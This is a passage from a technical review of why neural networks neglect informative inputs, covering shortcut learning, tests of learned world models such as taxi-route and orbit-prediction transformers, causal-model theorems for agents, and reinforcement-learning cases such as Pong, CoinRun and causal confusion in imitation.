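where η is the size of the training steps. In a linear model with two independent features of variance 9 and 1, for instance, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the first pattern, it has removed only 40% of the error in the second.

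Hermann and colleagues calculated, for their own data, how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in each feature's scale. In a linear network, it is always equally sensitive to both features. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger αμ, the product of the feature's scale and its class separation. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the ReLU network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times the core feature's.

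This result shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so very small changes in scale would have almost no effect. The proof also assumes a very wide network and very little noise within each class, and replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The theorem covers only this case, although Hermann and colleagues describe the bias as inevitable in nonlinear networks.

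Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute the assumption about noise. In their model, the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. The directions towards the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so even a linear network learns the shortcut first. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has size

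$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k},$$

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and σ̄² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 90% of the examples and another has 10%. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.990. With a variance of 1, they are 0.47 and 0.09. The shortcut therefore keeps its influence after training only if the examples vary enough within each cluster, and Lim and colleagues argue that real data do.

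The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bias. Lim and colleagues' formula gives the linear function with the smallest average squared error on the training distribution. Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal linear classifier's reliance from the model's, and for two classes their method chooses the same direction as least squares. A network with Lim and colleagues' weights would therefore have no shortcut bias on Hermann and colleagues' measure, however much it used the shortcut. If a nonlinear classifier could do better on the clustered data, the linear network's reliance on the shortcut might instead result from misspecification.

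Puli and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a main cause of shortcut learning is that training with the logistic loss tends to maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Lim and colleagues also tested this explanation. They show that when a strong penalty on large outputs stops margins from growing, the boundary approaches the one learned with squared error, which can still favour the shortcut. Gradient starvation under the logistic loss therefore cannot be the only cause.

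The researchers extended the idea to a standard image network by measuring how closely a set of labels matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The labels that the network tended to learn in place of the true ones were the closer match. However, the researchers had chosen those labels from the network's predictions. The experiment therefore supports an association between how quickly a network learns a feature and how much it relies on it, but does not test whether they could have used the kernel to identify the shortcut in advance.

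### Training in small batches

A network may also turn out differently if it is trained on all the examples at once rather than a few at a time. Each update in *full-batch* training uses the average gradient over the whole data set, while *mini-batch* training, which is much more common, uses a small random sample for each update.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats training as a game in which each example is a player with two strategies. One strategy mainly trains a part of the network that detects the core feature, and the other a part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is the reduction in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

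The game has two equilibria, one for each strategy. With full batches, an example's payoff depends on the majority strategy, which is usually the shortcut because the network learns it early. Some small batches happen to contain mostly examples that use the core strategy, and those examples then get a high payoff. The core part of the network also has more left to learn, because the shortcut part has had more training. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, full-batch training eventually settles on the shortcut and mini-batch training on the core feature.

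The proof assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits labelled by whether they were below 5, with colours that usually matched the label. They then retrained its last layer to detect either digits or colours, and found that it used three neurons for digits and a different one for colour. But they had penalised the absolute values of the new weights, which would favour using few neurons even if many carried the same information.

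Li and colleagues also compared full-batch and mini-batch training on this task. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. The test digits had the same relationship between colour and label as the training digits, so these scores do not directly measure reliance on colour. A classifier that used only colour would get about 90%, so both networks must have made substantial use of the digits. The examples' gradients are more relevant evidence. After full-batch training they still separated mainly by colour, whereas after mini-batch training they separated by digit class.

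Random batches do not always remove the bias. Hermann and colleagues used batches of 64 and still found a strong preference for available features. Shah and colleagues also trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard mini-batch method, and their networks relied only on a feature that was right at most 95% of the time, even though the data also contained features that were always right. Li and colleagues' theorem may describe a real influence on training, but its assumptions do not seem to hold in those experiments.

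Li and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour. They interpret this as a stronger shortcut bias. Some of the increase could be sensible, though, because colour appears in many pixels and a network can average the noise away, whereas the shape of a digit may depend on just a few. Comparing the network with an optimal classifier at each noise level would show how much of the increase is sensible and how much is bias.

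### Parity tasks

Researchers can use parity problems to make a feature extremely hard to learn without making it less predictive. The input is a string of *d* bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset contains an odd or even number of ones. In *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the subset is about half the string. For longer strings, no single bit gives any information about the label, so the best linear model gives every bit a weight of zero. A nonlinear network can represent the rule exactly, but it has to learn which bits are in the subset.

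Paren compares a multilayer perceptron with a transformer. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, reads the bits as a sequence and combines them with attention layers. The perceptron learned 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples and 22-bit parity from 80,000. With the same fixed number of training steps, the transformer also learned 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples, but did worse with larger data sets. When every example was new, it failed on strings longer than 10 bits.

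The table gives the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit parity, where guessing would score 0.5. In the last two columns, the number of training steps rises with the number of examples.

| Examples | Fixed steps, training | Fixed steps, test | Scaled steps, training | Scaled steps, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.817 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.867 | 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 0.594 | 0.549 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
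| 80,000 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a fixed number of steps, the transformer failed to learn the rule from both 2,400 and 80,000 examples, but for different reasons. It memorised the smaller set without learning a rule that worked on new strings, so it had too little data. It couldn't even fit the larger set, so it had too little training, and ten times as many steps produced perfect accuracy. The model family was the same in both cases and contained the correct rule. (Both methods used the same number of steps for 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row gives a rough idea of the variation between runs.)

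Paren also made parity features noisy and combined them. Transformers tolerated noise better, while perceptrons were better at learning long strings. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with a different learning rate and more regularisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. It still suggests that a feature's availability depends on the network as well as the data.

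When Paren gave networks two parity features that differed in length and predictivity, both architectures learned to use the more predictive one in every case with at least 80,000 examples. The transformer also trained for more steps on larger data sets. Paren's networks showed a much weaker preference for easy features than Shah and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the easier feature in Paren's data often left many errors, so the networks kept learning.

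A harder test combined one perfect feature with five weak ones that were right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but had difficulty using the perfect feature when it was 10 bits or longer. When 16-bit parity was the only feature, each had learned it from the same number of examples in a tenth as many training steps.

Gradient starvation does not fully explain this result. If the weak features make their errors independently, a majority vote among the five is right only 68% of the time, which leaves plenty of error for the perfect feature to remove. The networks also did better when the weak features were 2 bits long than when they were 4 or 6, although shorter features are easier to learn and should cause more starvation. Longer weak features add bits to the input, which may make it easier to memorise the examples and harder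 to find the right subset of bits.

### Testing the model family directly

In each of these cases, a network neglected a feature even though its family contained a rule that used it. A low reliance ratio is therefore poor evidence that a family is misspecified. These cases don't show that misspecification rarely causes low reliance, however, because the researchers deliberately chose networks that could represent the planted rules.

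Hermann and colleagues varied capacity and found that greater depth increased the bias. If the networks had been too limited to represent the right rule, one would expect greater depth to reduce it. Paren varied network width and the amount of data. On a task with five features, where the more predictive ones were harder to learn, a small transformer did best with 8,000 examples, and perceptrons did better with more. Neither comparison isolates misspecification, because Hermann and colleagues' linear and ReLU families both contained the optimal rule, and changing a network's width also changes how it trains.

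A cleaner test would change whether the model family contains the true rule while changing as little else as possible. Suppose the label is the product of two random bits, each 1 or −1, and a separate shortcut matches the label 80% of the time. The best linear model gives both bits a weight of 0 and the shortcut a weight of 0.6, however much data it has. If the researcher adds the product of the bits as a fourth input, a linear model can represent the true rule, and the best weights are 1 for the product and 0 for the shortcut. There is only one best solution in each case, so with enough data and training, any change in the model's reliance on the shortcut must come from the change in the family.

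The researcher could then train a network on the original three inputs, with a hidden layer so that it can compute the product itself. If the network still doesn't use the two bits, the researcher can add data and training steps separately, as Paren did, to find out which was missing.

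## Tests of the environment model a network has learned

Researchers need evidence that a network's environment model is wrong, other than the network's neglect of an input, before they can attribute the neglect to that error. They can look for this evidence by checking whether the network treats equivalent situations alike, or by training it on a new task in the same environment.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

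A sequence model predicts the next item in a list, such as the next turn in a route. A common test of its environment model measures how often the sequence model's top prediction is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how weak this test is with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

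"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A model that fails is relying on a part of the history that no longer matters. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the right continuations after each. A model that fails this test may be ignoring a part of the history that still matters.

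The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained some networks on shortest routes and others on random ones. In the table, distinction recall is the share of the true differences between two states that the network detects, and all scores except the percentages run from 0 to 1.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
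|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low recall of the shortest-route networks is only partly a fault. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would have low recall, because it would give no probability to a legal turn that no shortest route takes. The compression failures are more clearly a fault, because the shortest route onward from an intersection does not depend on how the taxi got there.

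Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over existing streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't fully explain the network's map.

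The errors in the networks' maps affected their routes when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would include a detour, about the same as the drop in valid routes. This suggests that one detour was usually enough to make the network fail. The random-route network still completed 51% of its routes when the chance of a detour was 75%.

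The random-route network was the same size as the one trained on altered street lengths, so the difference between them cannot be due to the model family. The random routes were more varied, and there were about three times as many. Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. One trained on computer-generated games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored about equally on earlier tests.

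### Predicting forces from orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network's environment model by giving the network new tasks. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

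Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and applied to other problems as well:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *F* is the force between a planet and its sun, the two *m*'s are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the force to see whether it had learned anything like this law. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to describe five random samples of its predictions.

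| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor | Inputs in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\Big/\left(\frac{1}{r}+m_2\right)$ | Distance and one mass |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | One mass |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | One mass |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | Distance and one mass |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | One mass |

None of the formulas contains all three inputs, and three formulas leave out distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

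The formulas are weak evidence about which inputs the network used. All five describe the same network, so the differences between them may come from the search. If the predictions do not follow any short formula, the search can return a different poor fit each time. Changing the distance in an input orbit and measuring the change in the predicted force would test reliance more directly.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly infer the mass from the positions, while the comparison method received it directly. The researchers partly made up for this disadvantage by including two force values from each test system in the training data.

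This objection applies less to two other results. First, the network predicted forces poorly even in our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference. Second, when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which visibly affect each other's motion, the search returned a force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ. This force falls with distance but still omits one of the masses.

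Better evidence of a wrong environment model came from 100 small artificial tasks. In each, the network trained on 100 examples whose correct output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. It often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb. However, a network may also contain information that a short period of extra training does not use.

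### Changing the orbit network

Some of the failure probably came from how the network received positions. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the best linear estimate of position from the trained network's codes had an R² of only 0.86, and that a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points in those codes. Without accurate positions, the network would have had difficulty working out distances.

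Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on simpler orbits. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers rather than bins and added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to correct small errors before they built up. With the best amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins. Probes showed that the new networks' representations depended on how many past positions they could use.

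| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

In these simulations, two successive positions are enough to determine the next one. A network given 100 positions could therefore apply the same rule as a network given two and ignore the other 98, so its model family was broad enough to include that rule. It represented the ellipse instead, and its long forecasts were more accurate than those of the two-position network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. An ellipse is also a correct description of these orbits, and nothing in the training task favoured a force law.

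This reply changes the diagnosis but leaves the question largely open, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test of learning forces from examples. Their probes may also detect a force that the network never computes as a separate step. Acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions, so the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one already contain the direction and size of the force. All the simulated suns also had the same mass, so the networks did not have to learn how a sun's mass affects the force.

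### What capable agents must have learned

A network can evidently do well on one prediction task without a correct model of its environment. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent cannot make good decisions under a large set of changes to its environment without an approximate causal model, which describes which variables affect which others and how strongly. The agent's decisions determine this model, and the model is exact if the decisions are always optimal.

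The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent can bet that the sky will be sunny, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or it can make no bet. The researcher wants to find *p*, the probability of sun. The researcher tells the agent that the sky will be made cloudy with probability *q* and otherwise left alone. The expected gain from betting is then

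$$(1-q)(2p-1)-q,$$

which is zero when *p* = 1/(2(1 − *q*)). If the agent stops betting once *q* reaches 0.375, then *p* must be 0.8. With enough changes of this kind, a researcher can work backwards through the causes of the payoff.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that different conditions call for different decisions. It also assumes that a decision does not alter the other variables that determine the payoff. A bet on the weather meets this assumption, but a greenhouse controller does not, because opening the vents changes the temperature. The recovered model covers only variables that affect the payoff.

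An agent that meets these conditions will do worse than it could under at least one of the changes if it ignores a variable that affects the best decision under some of them.

The later theorem by Richens and colleagues, on agents that pursue many goals in a single environment, also limits how wrong the recovered model can be. Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to *n* steps, where *n* is more than 1, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability of a transition is then at most

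$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where *P* is the true probability. With *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens 1% of the time, it is about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. A greenhouse agent could meet this standard while acting as though a vent that jams once in 100 attempts never jams. The limit falls to 0.01 only when the agent can handle goals of about 221 steps.

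The guarantee requires competence at every goal the proof uses, but the method may work for less reliable agents. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no useful limit on the error. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

Even a perfect agent of this kind does not need to know every causal relationship. Suppose temperature and humidity always change together in a greenhouse. To plan, the agent needs to know how likely each combination is after each action, but not which of the two affects the other. The direction of causation would matter if someone installed a dehumidifier, which is the kind of change Richens and Everitt's theorem covers.

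Both theorems show how to recover the true environment from an agent that performs well, so they cannot directly reveal a wrong model. Richens and colleagues describe a variation for an agent that acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, and researchers can compare it with the real environment. This assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which may not be true if the agent simply has a habit of ignoring one sensor.

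### Omissions that a task permits

Narrow agents fall outside both theorems, and they can do perfectly well with a model that leaves out much of their environment. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, a model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same expected rewards for the decisions under consideration, even if it gets other things wrong. In one common form, this requires

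$$\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \;=\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The right side contains the true reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* and the true probabilities *p* of the states that may follow. The hats on the left side mark the model's versions. The function *v* estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Only the totals have to match, and only for the actions and functions *v* that matter to the task, so the model can leave out any variable that does not change those totals.

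Suppose a greenhouse agent earns 1 point whenever the temperature is on target, and humidity has no effect on temperature. The agent can either heat the greenhouse with the vents shut or open the vents.

| Action | Chance of right temperature | Chance of damp air | Original payoff | Payoff if damp air costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat with vents shut | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Open the vents | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

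A planner using a model without humidity correctly chooses to heat with the vents shut. If the grower later starts to lose plants to mould, and damp air lowers the payoff by one point, the best choice is to open the vents. The old model cannot predict humidity, so the planner still keeps the vents shut and gets a payoff of 0.1 instead of 0.7.

This omission can occur because the original objective never rewarded predicting humidity, even if the model family is broad, data is plentiful and there is no penalty on using inputs. A researcher could check this explanation by training the same kind of model on the new rewards. If it then learned to predict humidity, the model family was already adequate.

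The Othello networks in the 2025 study showed signs of a similar omission. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. A network doesn't need the other details of the board to predict a legal next move. On new tasks, networks also tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves more than boards with different ones.

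But the networks had learned more than they needed to predict moves. A transformer first trained to predict moves could then learn to tell which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained on that task from scratch.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a theoretical reason why training on many tasks might produce a more complete model. They treat all variables as bits and measure a function's complexity by the largest number of bits it must multiply together. They prove that, for a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that first recovers the hidden variables behind the data. With many tasks, recovering those variables can save more complexity than it adds, because every task can use them.

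In the theorem, the solution with shared variables is simpler if the total saving across tasks exceeds *d*², where *d* is the number of hidden variables. With three hidden variables and a saving of one unit per task, ten tasks are enough. The result applies to a learner that prefers the least complex solution by this measure, and real networks may only approximate that preference.

### Choosing what to include in a model

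An agent that expects new goals could decide for itself which variables are worth modelling. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose that an agent should add an element to its model if the element makes enough new goals achievable to justify its cost. When the agent cannot list every possible model and goal, it estimates the value of an element σ as

$$q\sum_{g}\big[p(g\mid M\cup\{\sigma\})-p(g\mid M)\big]-\lambda c,$$

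where *M* is the current model, *p* is the observed rate of success at goal *g*, and *q* is the estimated chance that the element is valid. The sum covers a sample of goals that the agent cannot yet achieve but that the element might make possible. The last term is the cost of including it.

Suppose adding humidity to the greenhouse model would raise success at one goal from 0 to 0.6 and at another from 0 to 0.3, a total gain of 0.9. If *q* is 0.8 and the cost term is 0.2, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52, so the agent adds humidity. If all its goals concerned temperature, the gain would be zero and the score −0.2, so it would leave humidity out.

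In Gabaix's theory and the maze-planning model of Ho and colleagues, an agent similarly weighs how useful a variable is against the effort of representing it. One objection is that such an agent would need the full model to know what to leave out. Dai and colleagues partly avoid this objection because their agent measures success by trying out plans in the environment. But the agent can only try goals it has thought of, so it may still omit a variable that a later task requires.

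An experiment also tested whether people choose models in this way. Seventy participants had to work out how the properties of some flasks affected one another, and could observe them in coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine observations separated more values but were noisier, and medium detail was the best choice under the theory. Over the tasks, participants' use of medium detail rose from 35% to 46%, while their use of coarse detail fell from 25% to 17%, so they were not just choosing the simplest description. Participants who used medium detail more often also achieved more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

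### Robots whose relevant inputs change

Some designers build input sparsity into an agent's environment model by assuming that each variable depends on only a few others. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in eight common benchmark tasks for simulated robots. They calculated how a small change in each variable would affect every variable at the next step, and looked for effects that stayed at zero across many runs.

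In four of the tasks, none of the possible effects were always zero, and in the others, between 5% and 19% were. Even these zeros may have a simple explanation. In two tasks with running robots, 17 of the 324 possible effects on the next state were zero, the number expected if a single variable, such as the robot's position along the track, affected only itself.

The figures depend on a strict definition of zero. Pandaram and colleagues counted any effect larger than 10⁻¹² as real, and a model could ignore many effects above that size without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Their results therefore do not rule out that a short list of inputs would be good enough in practice.

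Sparsity was greater in particular situations. In one task, a robot finger has to turn an object. While the finger is pushing the object, the two affect each other and few effects are zero. When the object spins freely, many more effects are zero, because the finger's movement doesn't affect the object until the next contact.

A model with one fixed list of inputs cannot represent this pattern. Suppose each unit of push changes the object's speed by one unit during contact and has no effect otherwise. Suppose also that contact occurs in 10% of steps and that the finger's movements vary equally with and without contact. The best fixed weight on the push is then 0.1, so the model has a reliance ratio of 0.1 during contact and also responds to finger movements that have no effect. With the proportional attention cost from Gabaix's theory and κ = 0.2, the best weight is zero, so the model ignores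 the finger.

In this example, the misspecified family causes the neglect, because a model that could multiply the push by an indicator of contact would use a weight of 1 during contact and 0 at other times. The fixed model's average response of 0.1 equals the average of the correct responses, so to detect the problem in a trained network, a researcher would need to measure its reliance on the finger separately with and without contact.

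## Which observations reinforcement-learning agents use

A robot finger can learn when its pushes matter by pushing at different times, which a network trained on fixed recordings cannot do. But acting helps an agent separate two variables only if its actions can affect how they vary together. If the two always vary together whatever the agent does, no amount of exploration will reveal which one matters.

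### Pong agents that need their opponent

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses the ball loses the point. An agent sees the whole screen, including the ball and both paddles. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good predictor of the ball's height. An agent could return many shots just by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's.

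*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) tested trained agents on a version of Pong that hides the opponent. The agents easily beat the opponent in the original game but could not return the ball in the altered one, even though the ball and their own paddle were still visible.

These agents had never seen a screen with only one paddle, so the unusual image might have disrupted their networks even if they did not use the opponent's position. A later study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse et al., 2025), avoids this problem with a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. The agents again did much worse. The study also simplified other Atari games. Agents with various algorithms and network designs did much worse on the simpler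 versions, while people did not.

Changing the opponent during training is another way to test the explanation. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a custom version of Pong with two kinds of opponent. One always follows the ball. The other follows the ball only as it approaches, and moves at random while the ball travels towards the agent. The results suggested that agents trained against the constant follower used its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position and adapted poorly to other conditions.

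The erratic opponent removes this clue when the agent needs it, and it was surprisingly hard to train against. After 10,000 training iterations, the baseline agent could not score above 15 points. The paddle may also have been easier for the network to detect than the ball, which was only two pixels across in these experiments.

The Pong results are good evidence that correlated training data can make an agent rely on the wrong object, but weaker evidence that the agent's internal model is wrong. During training, the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so a model that treats the opponent's paddle as a marker for the ball is nearly correct until someone changes the opponent.

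### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they headed for the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

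In Pong, the opponent's paddle helps the agent locate the ball. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could attribute the reward equally well to getting the coin or to reaching the end. It could predict every jump and every enemy correctly and still choose the wrong explanation, and exploring the training levels would not have revealed the mistake.

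Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in a small share of the levels, and these agents reached the coin more often in the test. The network could therefore learn to look for the coin, but the original agents had lacked training data in which the coin and the end of the level were in different places.

### When an extra input makes driving worse

An agent trained to imitate recordings of an expert can rely on a variable caused by the expert's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light may learn to brake whenever it is on, instead of braking for pedestrians.

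Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes five times for ten frames each. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame starts and stops one frame late each time. It makes ten errors in total, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. When this policy drives the car, it never brakes, because the light never comes on. A policy that watches for pedestrians and matches the driver in only 97% of frames would be much safer.

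In several simulated tasks, including Atari games, De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of networks trained to imitate the expert. The networks then performed worse when they had to act for themselves. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving experiments in which networks that saw past frames predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse, like the copycat policies in *Fighting Fire with Fire*.

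De Haan and colleagues looked for the right inputs by training one network to work with many different subsets of them. They then chose between the subsets by letting the policy act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. The method worked without a larger family of policies, which suggests that the problem was in the recorded demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning would probably also stop an agent from relying on the brake light. An agent that ignored pedestrians would hit some of them during training and lose reward. The light is correlated with the need to brake only because the expert drives well, so the correlation soon breaks down with a worse driver. In Pong and CoinRun, the misleading feature stays correlated with the useful one even when the agent plays badly.

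Extra inputs can also slow learning without misleading the agent. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a large simulated arena. The agents saw only a small area around them. Limiting their view further, to what lay in front of them, improved early learning, perhaps because the network had less to process. Agents with the two kinds of view behaved very differently, but their final scores did not show this.

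### Explanations that fail a test

Saliency maps for the Pong agents could easily have been misleading. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which Delfosse and colleagues note would suggest that the agent aims to send the ball past its opponent. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but hiding the opponent was much more informative because the maps could not show whether the agent was aiming away from the paddle or using it to find the ball.

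Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested several such explanations by changing one part of a game at a time. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim through it. When Atrey and colleagues moved or mirrored the pattern of bricks, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap.

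They also tested whether an agent in the maze game Amidar pays attention to enemies when they come close. Experiments that moved the enemies gave little support for this. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. A failed test like this rejects one interpretation of the saliency map but does not by itself identify what the agent uses instead.

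Simmons-Edler and colleagues used regression to predict which food patches their foraging agents would return to, based on each patch's history. Agents favoured patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. Nearby water made no apparent difference.

This shows which variables correlate with the agents' choices, but the agents might have responded to something else correlated with those variables. A researcher could test the effect of predators by replaying an episode with the predators removed from one patch and checking whether the agent returns to it. The study does include an intervention on memory as a whole. Agents did much worse with a network that could not carry information from one moment to the next, so past observations clearly mattered, but this does not identify which ones.

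### Few active neurons

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports agents that played Pong with very few active neurons. Their first layers had fixed random weights and turned the screen into 3,136 numbers, which then passed through two trainable layers of 64 neurons each. In the comparison agents, every layer was trainable. Norton counted a neuron in the first 64-neuron layer as active if its average output was above 0.01.

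| Game | Active neurons, frozen features | Active neurons, trainable features |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, no randomness | 1–3 | 58–64 |
| Pong, increasing randomness | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |
| Breakout, with randomness | 17–25 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders, with randomness | 42 | 61 |

The randomness comes from "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Without sticky actions, the same moves always have the same result, so an agent could win partly by memorising a sequence of moves. Some of the lowest neuron counts may reflect this memorisation, although one Pong agent used only three neurons even with sticky actions throughout training.

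When Norton switched off the active neurons, the Pong agents lost every point, for a score of −21. When he switched off all the others instead, the agents played as well as before. But the collapse was almost guaranteed, because if the other neurons output nearly nothing, switching off the active ones gives the next layer almost the same input at every moment. The test also gave −21 after only 5 million training steps, when the intact agents were still playing at about the level of chance.

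An agent with few active neurons can still use many input features, because each of these neurons has 3,136 incoming weights and can combine information from the whole screen. A researcher would have to hide or move objects on the screen to find out which ones these agents use.

Even as a measure of how compressed a network's activity is, the count can mislead. Norton also calculated the participation ratio,

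$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where each λ is the variance of the neurons' activity along one independent direction. If the activity varies equally along four directions and not at all along others, the ratio is 4, however many neurons take part. In Breakout with sticky actions, a trainable agent had 51 active neurons but a participation ratio of only 3.6 in the next layer. The frozen agents had 17 to 25 active neurons and average ratios of about 10 to 14. The trainable agent therefore used more neurons, but their activity was more redundant. Norton had only one trainable agent in this comparison, and its ratio was 8.9 without sticky actions.

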